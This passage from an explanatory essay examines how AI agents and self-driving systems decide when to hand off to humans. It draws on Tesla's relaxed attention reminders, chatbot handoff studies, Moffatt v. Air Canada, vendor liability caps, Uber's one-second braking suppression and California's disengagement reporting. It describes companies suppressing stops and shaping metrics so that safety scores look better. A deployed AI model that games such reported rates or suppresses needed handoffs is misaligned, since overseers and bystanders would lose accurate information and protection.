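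Drivers call the warnings "nags", and Tesla has been relaxing them for years. In 2023 its chief executive, Elon Musk, confirmed that the company would gradually reduce the reminder to put pressure on the steering wheel as safety improved, according to the car news site Teslarati. That year, Tesla also recalled about 2 million cars to make sure drivers paid attention while using Autopilot, its simpler system.

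Musk has given both a commercial reason and a safety reason for letting drivers text while using FSD. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, he said the company almost felt comfortable allowing it, because "that's really what people want to do". Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, notes that Musk's pay plan includes a goal of 10 million active FSD subscriptions. His safety reason, reported in Tesla Oracle's *FSD v14* (2025), is that drivers switch FSD off, text, and switch it on again, which he considers less safe than texting with it on. He said Tesla would look at its safety statistics first. A month later, he told a user that the latest version allowed texting, depending on the surrounding traffic.

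His safety argument, like Anthropic's, is that people get round a stop they dislike and do something worse. But Anthropic replaced an inattentive human with another check, whereas the driver is the check on FSD. Looser reminders might also encourage texting among drivers who never switched the system off to do it, and that added risk could outweigh the gain from those who did. Alexandra Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told Rogelberg that encouraging drivers to multitask would invalidate existing safety assessments, because these assume the driver is still involved.

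The formal rules remain stricter than Musk's remarks. Nearly every American state bans texting at the wheel, and Tesla's fine print still required an attentive driver in November 2026 (Osmonbekov, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, 2026). The federal road safety agency has opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations and crashes with FSD. In another investigation, covering 3.2 million, it is examining whether the system fails to warn drivers when visibility is poor. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a congressman's letter to the transport secretary about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026.

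Subscriptions to Tesla's driver-assistance software reflect only what drivers want. Fewer reminders to watch the road may well keep more drivers subscribed, but subscription numbers don't capture the harm to a cyclist hit by an inattentive driver. Only regulators and verdicts against Tesla make the company take that harm into account.

### When customers can't reach a human

The lack of a handoff to a human also deters people, sometimes before they try the agent. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, surveyed 400 people about a recent contact with customer service. Chatbots had solved the problem in 34% to 42% of cases and human staff in 79% to 87%. People rated the chatbots 2.2 out of 5 and the staff 3.1, though most chatbot users had waited less than a minute.

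In the experiments that followed, participants earned a fixed reward once their request was resolved, so taking longer earned them nothing extra. They could queue for a person who would certainly solve the problem, or first try a bot, which had no queue but might fail and send them to one. Suppose the queue takes 10 minutes and the bot takes 2 but fails half the time. Trying the bot takes 7 minutes on average, so someone who only wanted to save time would choose it. Participants chose the bot less often than this reasoning predicts.

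They did so even when they weren't told which option was the bot. Kagan and colleagues call this *gatekeeper aversion* and trace it partly to a dislike of uncertain waits and partly to a dislike of transfers. Distrust of machines made it worse only when the waits were long. *Service bots turn off customers* (2023), the University of Alberta's account of other experiments, describes a similar bias, which the researchers overcame in one case by using a bot far faster than a human.

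Kagan and colleagues suggest that companies tell customers the average wait, be honest about what the bot can't do, and give people faster access to staff after it fails. A good handoff can thus bring more people to the AI agent, a benefit that a vendor will overlook if it treats handoffs only as lost fees.

The evidence closest to measured retention concerns a bank's chatbot. Kireyev cites a 2020 study by Li and colleagues in which 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single error where the conversation failed to progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. People may have given up for other reasons, and they left the chatbot, not necessarily the bank. But if a few failures are often enough to drive people away, customers who needed a human and didn't get one may soon stop using the agent.

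Two companies publicly changed course after replacing staff. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot. The finance workers' union said calls were rising and team leaders had to answer phones. The bank dropped the cuts in August and admitted it had misjudged its needs.

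These reversals show that companies can overestimate how many handoffs they can do without. They are little help in estimating K, because neither company attributed its decision to a specific number of lost customers. The bank reversed its decision after a dispute over workload. Both companies were also deployers, so their regrets would cost a vendor money only if they ended a contract or paid less for it.

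Lost customers are hard to count. Bain's *When AI Optimizes the Wrong Thing* (2026) argues that the savings from automated service appear in the current quarter, while a renewal that fails a year later is nearly impossible to trace to a particular decision. Its example is a phone company customer who spent two hours with a chatbot and then a human agent before a technician in a shop fixed his phone in under five minutes. Counting only the chats kept away from staff would not have shown the company this problem.

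### When a tiresome first tier pays

A business may also knowingly profit from service that frustrates people. In *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, Dukes and Zhu (2019) analysed companies whose front-line staff can offer only limited compensation. A customer who wants more has to escalate to a manager, which takes time and patience. Dukes and Zhu call this effort a *hassle cost*. Some customers decide that the extra money isn't worth the effort, so the company pays out less.

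Suppose 100 shoppers are each owed a $30 refund. The retailer lets its agent offer a $10 credit, and only a human can approve the full amount. Forty of the shoppers accept the credit because arguing for the other $20 is too much trouble. The retailer saves $800 in refunds and $240 in handling, or $1,040 in total.

The scheme makes money only if few enough shoppers leave. If 20 move to a competitor and each would have brought in $100 of future profit, the retailer loses $2,000 and the scheme fails. If only 5 can switch, the retailer loses $500 and the scheme still makes money. Captive customers, such as those with only one local broadband company, are therefore the most likely to face a tiresome first tier.

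Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* reports that Dukes and Zhu relied on anecdotes and published accounts and did not measure service across industries. Their model shows that the strategy can be profitable, but not how many companies use it. The model also predates current AI agents, which make a first tier much cheaper to run and can repeat an offer indefinitely.

Such a deployer reverses the vendor's usual incentive, because it is paying partly for the agent's failure to hand shoppers over to a human. A vendor that fixed this failure might lose the account. Shoppers who give up may even count as resolved cases.

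### Whether competition can find the right rate

In the optimistic case, vendors lose users to competitors if their agents stop too often or make serious mistakes. Users do seem to switch models in response to refusals. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes between pairs of models to estimate how refusal policies affect market shares. Proprietary models gave better responses but refused more, which let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. Coding agents add some support, since developers who approve almost every command still reject many plans. A vendor that followed their preferences would remove needless approval requests and keep the useful ones.

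Competition can also reward companies for treating service as more than a cost. Bain points to the travel site Booking.com, which uses AI to make service better as well as cheaper. Fewer of its customers now contact a live agent, satisfaction is higher, and its service cost per reservation fell by roughly 10% in a year.

However, users notice needless handoffs more readily than wrong answers. If the agent hands over all 100 headphone questions, every shopper has to wait. If it answers them all, everyone gets a quick reply, and the 20 with wrong answers may find out only when their parcels come back. Even a perfectly competitive market would probably penalize waiting too heavily. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study preferred a false answer to a refusal even when they doubted the answer.

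Competition among vendors also depends on buyers' choices. A retailer that sees a high resolution rate and a low bill has little reason to switch vendors, and its shoppers did not choose the agent. People outside the transaction, such as other drivers, have no influence.

Competition is therefore much better at removing needless stops than at preventing missed ones. It works best for coding agents and similar tools, where the person who pays uses the product every day and can check much of its work. A business that buys a support agent can't rely on competition unless it checks the silent cases itself.

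Such a business can also measure part of the loss directly. None of these experiments followed customers for months, but a retailer can do so using its purchase records. If it sends a random share of questions to staff, as in an audit of the vendor's count, it can compare how many people in each group buy again within six months. It would need about 1,500 shoppers in each group to reliably tell a repurchase rate of 40% from one of 35%, and handing that many questions to staff would cost $9,000. A gap would show how much the retailer loses in sales by relying on the agent. The vendor would lose money only if the retailer cancelled or used the figures to negotiate better terms.

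## Working out who pays when the agent is wrong

A wrong answer can cost a vendor money even if no customer leaves, because the vendor may have to pay for the harm. How much it expects to pay depends on how many injured people make claims, whether they claim against the vendor or the deployer, and what the contract between the two companies allows.

### Adding liability to the vendor's rule

Let L be the *liability share*, the part of the harm from wrong answers that the vendor itself ends up paying for. Each wrong answer then costs the vendor L × H on average, which affects its choice in the same way as K, the business lost per wrong answer. With liability alone, the vendor's threshold is

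(L × H − s × F) / (L × H + (1 − s) × F).

With the retailer's figures, a vendor wants its agent to stop only if its liability, L, is above 1.5%. When L is about 16%, or $6.27 of every $40, the vendor wants the right threshold, 85%. When L is 100%, it wants a threshold of 97.5%.

Full liability makes the agent stop too often because the vendor pays for the harm but not for the human. The vendor loses a fee of a dollar or less on each handoff, while the retailer pays a worker $6. If the vendor had to pay that $6 as well, its threshold would drop to about 83%, which is slightly too low because the vendor would still earn a fee when the agent answers.

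The retailer's 1,000 January questions show how precise L has to be. The costs leave out the vendor's fee and count the harm no matter who pays for it:

| Liability share | What the vendor wants to hand over | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2.8% | Nothing | $6,020 |
| 2.8% to 11.5% | Disputed charges | $4,020 |
| 11.5% to 49% | Disputed charges and returns under an exception | $3,320 |
| Over 49% | Those two and ordinary returns | $4,320 |

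Any share of liability between 11.5% and 49% leads to the right decision on all four kinds of question. Full liability costs $1,000 more than a share in that range, but $1,700 less than no liability.

Lost business and pricing also change the share of liability the vendor needs to bear. If each wrong answer already costs it $2 in lost business, a share of about 11% is enough for it to set the right threshold. If it charges a flat subscription, an extra answer earns it nothing, so any liability gives it a reason to hand every case to a human, and only the risk of annoying users would discourage it.

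The rule assumes that the vendor pays the same share of every loss and cares only about the average. In practice, the vendor may pay nothing for a thousand wrong answers and a very large sum for the next one. A risk-averse vendor will give too much weight to that large loss, while a short-sighted one will ignore it. The rule also assumes that a stop never causes harm, which is false if, for example, someone reporting a gas leak has to wait in a queue.

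### From the customer to the deployer

An injured customer usually turns to the deployer first, because it is the only company they have dealt with. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that people could not apply after travelling.

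Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within a week. In February 2023, after months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides still couldn't agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The link to the correct page therefore didn't protect the airline. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

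As Business Law Today notes, the decision came from a tribunal rather than a court, so it is a weak precedent. The tribunal also considered only the deployer and didn't mention any outside supplier of the chatbot, so the case doesn't settle what a vendor would have owed.

The effect of liability on a deployer depends heavily on how many people claim. If every misled passenger recovered $650 and a handoff cost $6, an airline that counted only its own costs would want its agent to stop for a human whenever it was less than 99% confident. If one in 20 recovered the money, that threshold would fall to 82%. Moffatt needed three months of emails and a tribunal to get the refund, and most people would probably have given up.

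### From the deployer to the vendor

A deployer that has compensated a customer can try to recover the money from its vendor, but the contract usually limits this. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. In a sample of AI contracts, 88% capped the vendor's liability and only 38% capped the buyer's. A warranty that the product would work as documented appeared in 17% of them, compared with 42% of contracts for online software in general.

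Online software vendors usually cap their liability at 12 months of fees, according to TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet)*. *Contracting around AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, adds that vendors typically disclaim or cap their liability for indirect losses. Some also require customers to *indemnify* them, meaning customers cover the vendor's losses if someone sues over how the customer used the AI. Customers can often get a higher cap by paying for an enterprise plan.

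A cap on liability affects the vendor differently from a fixed share of the harm. Suppose the retailer's agent answers everything and every month is like January. The vendor would bill about $11,300 a year, and its agent would cause about $72,000 of harm. If the vendor owed the full $40 for each wrong answer, it would reach a cap of one year's fees in less than two months, and each further mistake would cost it nothing. This would happen even though the cap limits its payments to 16% of the harm, which looks like exactly the right share. A vendor that expects to reach the cap has no more reason to make its agent stop for a human than a vendor with no liability.

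When losses are small, the vendor is unlikely to approach the cap. Of the $40 harm from a wrong answer, the shopper bears $25. Suppose one shopper in ten gets the full $25 back from the retailer, and the retailer recovers a fifth of those refunds from the vendor. The vendor then pays an average of 50 cents per wrong answer, a liability share of 1.25%, which is too low to affect when it wants the agent to stop.

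Two recent laws strengthen claims against AI companies, but neither helps this shopper much. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. This rules out an argument close to Air Canada's. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, or argue that someone else, such as the user, was partly at fault.

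The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, so someone injured by a defective agent can claim directly from the company that made it, without proving negligence. A contract can't exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person, so a cap agreed with the deployer doesn't protect the vendor from such a claim. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as the shopper's wasted postage. It could therefore raise L considerably for an agent that controls a car or a medical device, but barely change it for one that answers questions about returns.

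### Vendors that can't pay in full

Even without a cap, a vendor can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this weakens the incentive to be careful. A company with $30,000 in assets loses the same amount whether it owes $30,000 or $100,000, so it treats the larger claim as if it were the smaller one.

In his model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, which lowers the probability of an accident, P(x). The best choice for society minimises x + P(x) × H, where H is the harm an accident causes. A risk-neutral company with assets Y smaller than H minimises x + P(x) × Y. It therefore spends too little on care, and if its assets are small enough it spends nothing. For an AI agent, handing more cases to a human is one form of care.

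The problem is smaller under a *negligence* rule, where a company pays only if it failed to take proper care, than under *strict liability*, where it pays for any harm it causes. Suppose an agent's mistake could do $100,000 of harm and its vendor has only $30,000. If the agent carries on alone, the chance of that harm is 5%. Stopping for a human cuts the chance to 1% and costs the vendor $1,400, which is worthwhile because it avoids $4,000 of expected harm.

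Under strict liability, stopping saves the vendor only 4% of $30,000, or $1,200, so the vendor prefers to let the agent carry on. Under negligence, stopping frees the vendor from all liability, which saves it 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so it has the agent stop. The negligence rule works here only if courts know which cases a careful agent would hand over to a human, and there is no settled standard for that yet.

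Insurance can make up for a lack of assets, but poor companies have less reason to buy it. If the company with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of its premium pays for losses it would never have had to bear. Cover can also make a company less careful if the insurer can't observe its precautions. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance can reduce care in the same way.

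AI agents may be fairly easy to insure in this respect, because an insurer could run its own test cases to find an agent's threshold and require the vendor to report any change. Some insurers may prefer to avoid the risk, though. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Such an exclusion gives a wealthy vendor more reason to be careful, but makes a poor one more likely to leave its victims unpaid. A deployer should therefore check the vendor's policy as well as its own.

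### Stops that shift the blame

A vendor can also reduce L with a stop that makes the user the last person to act. If the user clicks "confirm" just before a mistake, the vendor can argue that the mistake was the user's. This can reduce L even if the stop prevents very little harm.

Suppose the retailer's staff had to approve all 100 of the agent's headphone answers and caught mistakes as rarely as Anthropic's paid testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The staff would catch about 3 of the 20 wrong answers, and about $690 of the $800 harm would remain. Without this approval step, a vendor with a 16% share of the liability would have paid about $125 for the 20 wrong answers. If approval made the staff fully responsible, the vendor would pay nothing.

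Stopping for a person is more likely to add safety when that person has information the agent lacks and the time and ability to use it. For example, asking a shopper whether her headphones go over or in her ears gives the agent information that changes the answer. Asking her to confirm that she has read the returns policy tells the agent almost nothing, but it gives the retailer a record that may help in a dispute.

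Tesla has used this defence in lawsuits over Autopilot, blaming the driver, who has to supervise the system. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that this worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking.

The strategy failed in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (Marquette University Law School, 2025) reports that the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

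Much of the case was about stops that Tesla had left out. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should have refused to run on a road like that one, that a camera should have checked whether McGee was watching, and that the car should have braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber, a business group that wants the verdict overturned, replies that McGee was overriding Autopilot by pressing the accelerator and that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that the automatic braking the plaintiffs wanted would make cars brake for things that aren't there, and perhaps cause a collision from behind. The concern about needless stops is fair, but it applies much less to refusing to run on unsuitable roads.

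A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the Chamber's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports.

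Tesla's share of the liability for this crash depends on whether punitive damages are included. Tesla would pay $43 million without them, a third of the total loss of about $129 million, and almost 1.9 times the total loss with them. Its average share across all Autopilot crashes must be much lower, because many crashes never lead to a claim and, as Carscoops notes, Tesla usually wins or settles.

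The victims in *Benavides* were also bystanders, who had never agreed to supervise anything. A warning gives a company a reasonable argument against a user who ignored it, but a weaker one against someone who never saw it. Similarly, under the EU directive, a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault, but the manufacturer still owes a bystander the full amount if a third party, such as the driver, was also to blame.

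### What happened when Mercedes accepted responsibility

Mercedes-Benz took a different approach with Drive Pilot, which let drivers look away from the road in certain conditions. The system gave drivers 10 seconds' warning when they had to take over, according to *Mercedes-Benz to take responsibility for self-driving risk* (2022). Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) explains that the car kept driving until the driver took over or, if they didn't, came to a controlled stop, turned on its hazard lights and called for help. The takeover request was a real safety measure because the design never relied on the driver to deal with an urgent hazard.

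Mercedes-Benz accepted liability for collisions directly caused by a fault in its automated driving system, except when drivers had "failed to comply with their duty of care". Thatcham Research's *Mercedes-Benz to accept liability for accidents when Automated Driving System engaged* gives the example of a driver who refuses to retake control when prompted. A takeover request could therefore still shift the blame to the driver, but only after the driver had a fair chance to respond.

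Mercedes limited its exposure by tightly restricting where and when Drive Pilot could run. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that it worked only on some highways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather, with clear road markings. American customers paid $2,500 a year for it. There can't have been many of them, since Mercedes-Benz USA's *DRIVE PILOT Software Update* (2025) covered 114 cars.

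In January 2026, Mercedes paused Drive Pilot, and a spokesman said it didn't offer customers much benefit. The updated S-Class instead gets a system that can handle city streets but needs constant supervision. But according to WardsAuto, Mercedes is developing a successor to Drive Pilot that would let drivers look away at up to 81 mph.

Other carmakers have made the same move. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its own eyes-off system from the updated 7 Series and that Stellantis shelved one in 2025. It attributes these decisions to high costs, weak demand and slow regulation as well as liability, so liability alone was probably not decisive. But all these companies could keep selling automation by leaving the driver responsible. If a carmaker bears much less liability when it requires drivers to watch the road than when it lets them look away, it has a reason to require watching,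 whether or not drivers actually do it. The same incentive could lead the vendor of an office agent to add approval requests instead of making the agent reliable enough to work alone.

### Too many warnings

Making a company pay for missed cases can also produce so many warnings that they stop being useful. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006; journal version 2011) studies this problem in banking. American banks have to report suspicious transfers to the government, and they can be fined for failing to report a transfer that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. The reports are also too brief to convey everything that made the bank suspicious.

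An example shows how the fine affects what the bank reports. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transfers are money laundering, and the bank's checks classify 90% of each kind correctly. They flag 108 transfers, of which 9 are money laundering. Each report costs the bank $50, and investigators uncover one in ten of the crimes it doesn't report.

If the bank fails to report a flagged transfer, it has a 1 in 120 chance of a fine, so it will report the transfer if the fine is over $6,000. For a transfer that looks innocent, the chance is about 1 in 8,900, so the bank will report every transfer if the fine is over about $446,000. Investigators with time for 100 cases would find about 8 crimes if the bank reported just the flagged transfers, but only 1 if it reported all 1,000.

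Takáts's full model adds the cost of checking transfers and the government's choice of how hard to investigate. As fines rise from zero, banks start to check their customers and prosecutions increase. When fines get too high, banks report everything and prosecutions fall back to their original level. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because it also pays for the useless checking and reporting.

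American data fit this pattern. Fines and restitution payments rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks and similar institutions filed about 20,000 more reports each year from 1997 to 2000, and about 45,000 more each year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency that collects the reports complained that banks were filing them to protect themselves, whether or not they suspected anything. These are national totals over a few years, though, and prosecutors' priorities may have changed after the attacks of September 2001.

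Later evidence from Italy is more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues compared how reporting changed at banks with and without an inspection (*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, 2019). Inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. Moderate pressure can therefore produce useful reports, as Takáts's model predicts for moderate fines.

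A vendor that pays for missed stops but not for needless ones has the same incentive as these banks. Its agent may hand off so many decisions that people start approving them without looking, much as doctors can come to ignore drug alerts when fear of malpractice claims fills a hospital's prescribing system with them. Takáts suggests lower fines, and a fee for each report so that banks bear some of the cost of filing too many. A contract could similarly charge the vendor for the time workers spend on its agent's handoffs.

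Agents also have an advantage over the banks in the model, because a handoff can include much more than a warning. If the agent passes on its draft answer, its level of confidence and the fact it is unsure about, the worker can deal with the doubtful cases first. At the retailer, a worker who read that the headphones might count as earphones would know what to check.

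## Reading published stopping rates: the record of self-driving cars

A contract that charges a vendor for missed or needless stops needs a count that both sides trust. California tried for more than a decade to get such a count from companies testing self-driving cars on its roads, which had to report each year how far their cars had driven themselves and how often a human had taken over. The state dropped the requirement in April 2026, for reasons that also apply to a software vendor's escalation rate.

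### What the companies counted

The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, mainly covered cases where the system detected its own failure and switched off, or where safety required the test driver to take control. Companies didn't have to count a takeover made to park for lunch, for example, and they decided for themselves whether safety had required a takeover.

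The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports each winter. Journalists divided the miles by the disengagements and ranked the companies. These are the best-known figures for 2019, from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, and the Chinese search company Baidu:

| | Miles driven | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Range that fits the count |
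|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 | 8,300 to 49,000 |
| Waymo | 1,454,137 | 110 | 13,219 | 11,000 to 16,100 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 | 9,600 to 15,700 |

The last column is a 95% confidence interval, assuming that disengagements happen at random. The three ranges overlap so much that the ranking would mean very little even if all three companies had counted in the same way on the same roads. Baidu ranked first on the basis of only six disengagements. A year earlier it had reported one about every 206 miles, so its score had improved 88-fold. Its software may have got much better in that time, but probably not 88 times better.

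Companies near the top of the table criticised it too. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's technology chief, argued in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020) that the figures don't show whether a car is ready for commercial service.

By the end, the reports also left out most of the driving. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the last reporting year, from December 2024 to November 2025, nearly half of them with no driver in the car. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, but companies didn't have to report disengagements by cars in commercial service. The disengagement rate for test cars therefore didn't cover the service the public was using.

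### How the rate can improve when the car doesn't

The simplest way to get a better score is to drive on easier roads. Suppose a car needs its driver once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 5,000 miles in the suburbs. It drives 100,000 miles in each of two years, with the same software:

| | Downtown miles | Suburban miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 75,000 | 25,000 | 80 | 1,250 |
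| Second year | 25,000 | 75,000 | 40 | 2,500 |

The score doubles, though the car hasn't changed. If the company then makes the car 25% better on both kinds of road but returns to the first year's routes, the score falls to about 1,560. The same problem affected the retailer's support agent when its correct stopping rate rose from 20% in November to 45% in January.

The solution is to calculate a rate for each type of road and apply those rates to a fixed mix of roads. California's reports didn't allow this, because they gave the type of road for each disengagement but not the miles driven on each type. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), asked the DMV to at least collect mileage by county and large city. The DMV decided not to require a breakdown by place, though it can request one.

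A company can also read "necessary for safety" narrowly. In its report for 2015, Google said its cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, but it listed only 341 disengagements over 14 months. Google replayed takeovers in a simulator to judge what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. This is a sensible way to find needless stops, but the published rate then depends on the company's own simulator.

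Apple's report for 2018 gives two disengagement rates for the same programme. Counting every takeover, its cars drove about 1.1 miles per disengagement. From July, Apple also kept a separate count of "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and the cars drove about 2,005 miles for each of these. The two figures cover different parts of the year, but most of the gap must come from the definition. Apple explained the change openly, but a reader who saw only the higher figure would have had a very different impression of the cars.

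A company could also raise its score by telling test drivers to wait before taking over. Suppose a driver takes control 100 times in a month, and in 60 of those cases the car would have recovered within two seconds. If the driver always waits two seconds, the count drops to 40 and the score rises by 150%. Waiting avoids 60 needless takeovers but delays the other 40, some of which may then come too late. Critics have long suspected that the ranking encouraged this, but their suspicion isn't evidence that a company told drivers to wait in order to improve its score.

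Some stops never counted as disengagements. If a driverless car freezes in an intersection, nobody takes the wheel until a recovery crew arrives, and the system may stay on the whole time. In August 2023, days after the state had allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock, the company's cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency responders. The California State Assembly notes that the DMV knew about such incidents only from social media and the news.

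### Uber's one-second pause

Uber's test programme in Arizona shows how a company can suppress stops in its software as well as its records. Arizona didn't require disengagement reports, but Uber set its own targets. In March 2018 the *New York Times* reported from internal documents that Uber was struggling to reach an average of 13 miles per intervention. That month, one of its test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe.

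*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, reconstructs what the car did. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it predicted her path poorly.

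The car detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for this situation, called *action suppression*, because false alarms could make its cars brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the car held back from hard braking to give the system time to check that the hazard was real, or the driver time to take over. When the pause ended, only 0.2 seconds remained, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. A car travelling at 43 mph that braked hard (at 7 metres per second squared) as soon as it detected the emergency would have hit her at roughly 15 mph.

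Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking so that it wouldn't interfere with Uber's own system. That left the driver as the only backup, and she was looking at a phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers as a contributing factor.

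The Safety Board documented the pause and Uber's reason for it, but did not show that the target of 13 miles led Uber to add the pause. The two are consistent with each other, because a company that wants a smoother ride has a reason both to set such a target and to suppress braking.

False alarms are also dangerous. The California State Assembly cites an analysis in which 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Federal regulators investigated Cruise over complaints of needless hard braking and closed the case after the company corrected its software. Uber was therefore right to want fewer false alarms, but the pause delayed the response to real hazards as much as to imaginary ones. Uber also relied on a backup person who had nothing to do for most of the day.

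### Why California stopped counting disengagements

The DMV first planned to require disengagement reports every month instead of every year, in a 2024 draft of new rules. SFMTA (2024) welcomed the change. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), objected to the extra work and questioned whether disengagements were a valid measure of safety. In June 2025, San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA (2025), still wanted disengagement rates among the minimum figures every company had to provide.

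In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV sided with the industry, writing that it "no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful metric" of safety. It accepted the companies' argument that a disengagement needn't mean anything went wrong, because drivers often take over for routine reasons or out of caution. In its reply to the county authority that had asked to keep the measure, the department also cited an "industry consensus" against it.

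The criticism is correct, as Apple's two rates show, but the industry would also have less to report if the DMV accepted it. Instead of abolition, the DMV could have defined a necessary takeover more tightly or had someone outside the companies check a sample. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* from an earlier round of rulemaking records that the AAA motoring clubs asked for more specific and consistent reporting.

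The new rules, approved on 28 April 2026, replace the single count with several narrower ones:

| New report | What counts | What may go uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | A takeover when the system is working as designed but misjudges the situation |
| Immobilisation | A car without a driver stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to collect it or drive it | A long wait for remote advice, after which the car moves on |
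| Hard braking | A test car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Almost everything on San Francisco's streets |

Companies must also report their mileage. Test programmes report monthly, and commercial services must now report immobilisations every quarter, which closes the largest gap in the old system. An immobilisation report must include how many minutes the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. These details reflect the harm a stop does much more closely than a count of disengagements alone did.

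SFMTA didn't necessarily oppose the change but called the definition of a system failure "entirely subjective". Suppose a test driver grabs the wheel because the car is about to pull out in front of a cyclist. The old rule covered this takeover because safety required it. Under the new rule, the company has to decide whether the car's misjudgement was a malfunction. If it decides the software worked as designed, the record could omit one of the most informative kinds of missed stop.

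The agency had a simpler objection to the rule on hard braking. Apart from freeways, San Francisco has almost no roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher, so the city with the most automated driving in California would produce almost no reports. A pedestrian can easily die at lower speeds. The DMV kept the threshold to concentrate on the most dangerous braking and avoid a flood of low-speed data. That aim is reasonable, but a rule could achieve it by including any hard braking for a pedestrian or cyclist, as the agency suggested.

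Outsiders may also get less data. The DMV used to publish each company's disengagement reports, and San Francisco asked it to keep giving researchers such data. The department replied that it may publish combined figures, but that raw reports could reveal trade secrets. Publishing only combined figures would end the misleading rankings, but it would also make it harder to tell whether a company had counted in its own favor.

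### Remote help and the San Francisco power cut

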